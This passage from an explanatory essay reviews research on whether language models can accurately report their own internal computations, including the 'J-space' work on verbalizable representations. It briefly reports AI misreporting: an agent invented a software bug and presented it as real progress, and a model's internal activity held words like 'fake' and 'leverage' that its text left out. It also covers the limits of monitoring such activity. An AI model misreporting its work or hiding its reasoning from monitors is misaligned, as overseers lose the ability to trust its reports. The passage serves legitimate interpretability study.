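The models could report effectively how much weight they gave each factor. They couldn't have inferred this from common sense, which wouldn't suggest that a buyer prefers noise. So they weren't relying on the kind of general theories that Nisbett and Wilson thought people use to explain their own choices.

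But the models could have inferred the weights in another way, by simulating a few choices and using the options they would pick. Another model trained on the same choices might then do just as well. To test for this, researchers compare a model trained to explain itself with a second model trained on the same information about the first. If the first has privileged access to its own workings, its explanations should be more accurate.

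*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports on models trained to do three tasks: describe what their internal features represent, predict the effects of changing their internal activity, and predict the effects of removing part of the input. In all three, models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable.

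In the feature task, an explainer did better the more similar it was to the model it was explaining. A model's advantage in explaining itself may therefore come from using the same internal code, in which case an exact copy should do just as well. That would still be useful to researchers, but it isn't quite what people mean when they say that only they know what they are thinking.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. It trained two models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and, separately, each other's. A model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model trained on its own. The paper also notes conflicting results from earlier experiments with planted hints, one of which found privileged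 access while another didn't.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions another negative result. Song and colleagues found that models predict their own *sampling temperature* no better than they predict other models'. This setting controls how randomly a system picks each word. The software applies it after the network has finished its calculation, so the network's only evidence of it is the words that come out. The result shows that models can't detect a setting applied outside the network, which has little bearing on whether they can report what happens inside it.

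The evidence for privileged access in models is therefore mixed, and weaker than the evidence Morris and colleagues found in people. This matters less for an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused her. She needs to know whether a different address would have changed the decision, and another model's prediction would be just as useful to her if it were as accurate. Both of the trained models in *Would this change your answer?* became much better at predicting the effects of changes, including on prompts from a source they hadn't trained on.

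### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for the internal activity that a model can put into words. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers measured how a small change in the activity at a middle layer affects the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts because a pattern of activity can promote different words in different contexts. For example, activity that represents a spider will promote "8" in a question about how many legs a spider has, but across many texts it should mostly promote "spider".

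Suppose a layer had only two units. On average, raising the first by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 2, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 1. If their activity is 3 and 1, the reading for "spider" is

2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5

The researchers do this for every word and list those with the highest readings. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects, and the activity it picks out the *J-space*. About 25 of these word patterns are typically active at any point in a text, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

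To test what the patterns do, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, found the pattern for "soccer" in the J-space, and replaced it with the pattern for "rugby". The model then said it had thought of rugby. The method selects patterns by their tendency to make the model say a word, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

A second test gives stronger evidence. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, but it never writes the word. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The models therefore seem to reason with some of the same patterns they use to report what they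 are thinking about.

Activity outside the J-space matters much less for reports. The researchers split the full pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and a part outside it. In a larger version of the sports test, swapping the inside part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the much larger outside part.

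They also adapted an introspection test like the one in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). They told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activity, and began its reply with a claim that it had detected one. When nothing was planted, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which had already appeared in the J-space while the model was reading the instructions. When the researchers planted "lightning" there, the model named lightning, and in most trials it named whichever concept they had planted. It didn't mention lightning earlier in its reply, so the planted pattern hadn't simply forced the model to say the word.

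These reports are closer to observations than to stories, because their content depends on something that isn't visible in the text. But the researchers supplied the opening claim of detection, which was false in the elephant case. The test shows that a model can name what is in its J-space, but not that it can tell a planted thought from one of its own or from no thought at all.

### What stays outside

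A model also uses information that has no effect through the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
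| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

After the swap, the model wrote fluent Spanish but answered direct questions as if the passage were French. It used information about the language in two places, and only one affected what it said about the language. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

Line breaks are another example. A model that continues a text with lines of equal length has to track how many characters it has written. Meanwhile, no number appears in the J-space, and swapping numbers there doesn't move the line break. If someone asks how long the line is, the number does appear, and a swap changes the answer. The model has copied information from a working routine into a form it can report. This resembles Karmiloff-Smith's representational redescription, which may take a child years but here happens within a single response.

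The division also resembles the one Nisbett and Wilson drew between the contents of our minds, which we often know, and the processes that produce them, which we often don't. In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5's J-space held 21, then 42, then 49. The model could probably report these intermediate results, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it could report how it added 4 and 17. The parallel routes in Haiku look like the sort of routine that stays outside the J-space, though nobody has tested this directly on the sum of 36 and 59.

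When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each point in a text, the model could still classify sentences, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. It got much worse at questions with a hidden middle step, and with the strongest suppression almost all its answers to them were wrong. Anthropic's summary that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is a little too broad. Even with these patterns suppressed, the model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Writing seems to serve some of the same functions as the J-space, which is further evidence that a chain of thought can help a model reach its answer.

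The method can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of the lists make no sense to the researchers. It also finds little in the first third of the network, where there may be nothing to report or the method may fail.

A model may also be able to report something without doing so. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "leverage" appeared in the J-space when the model's text didn't mention them. Similarly, a chain of thought might omit a hint that the model could have named if asked. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every dangerous plan, since a well-practised habit might run without it.

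### Training self-reports against the internals

Researchers can check a model's explanation against its internal computation, which people can rarely do with one another's explanations. This is how researchers found that Haiku had not done the carrying it described, even though its answer was right and its explanation was sensible.

Researchers can also use what they learn about a model's reasoning to train it to report that reasoning more accurately. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how heavily they weighed each factor in a decision, and the improvement carried over to preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. No one can train a loan officer this way, because nobody has thousands of his past decisions labeled with their true causes.

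Zaman and Srivastava warn that if developers train models to pass the hint test, the models may only learn to mention hints. A better training target is a fact about the model that doesn't depend on how convincing its report is, such as whether its answer changes when part of the input is missing. Facts about internal features are a riskier target because researchers' labels for those features can be wrong.

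Training can also make a self-report faithful by changing the behaviour it describes. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted agents' work on various tasks and trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on it in terms of principles such as honesty, but never trained it on the behaviour itself. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 (full admission) to 1 (presenting the invention as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. When the researchers suppressed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" in the J-space, it rose to 0.22.

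So what a model has learned to say about its conduct can affect what it does. Some philosophers think something similar happens when people commit themselves to a reason. But a model trained to recite principles could also recite them while acting for other reasons. On a second test, where the model was instructed to deceive users, suppressing the same kind of words reversed only part of the improvement, and the researchers don't know what produced the rest.

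A bank could apply the safer kind of training to its own system by rerunning thousands of old applications with one fact changed, training the model to predict which changes would reverse a decision, and testing it on applications it hadn't seen. If an applicant then received an explanation from the model that her address had made the difference, the bank could check it by rerunning her application with only the address changed.
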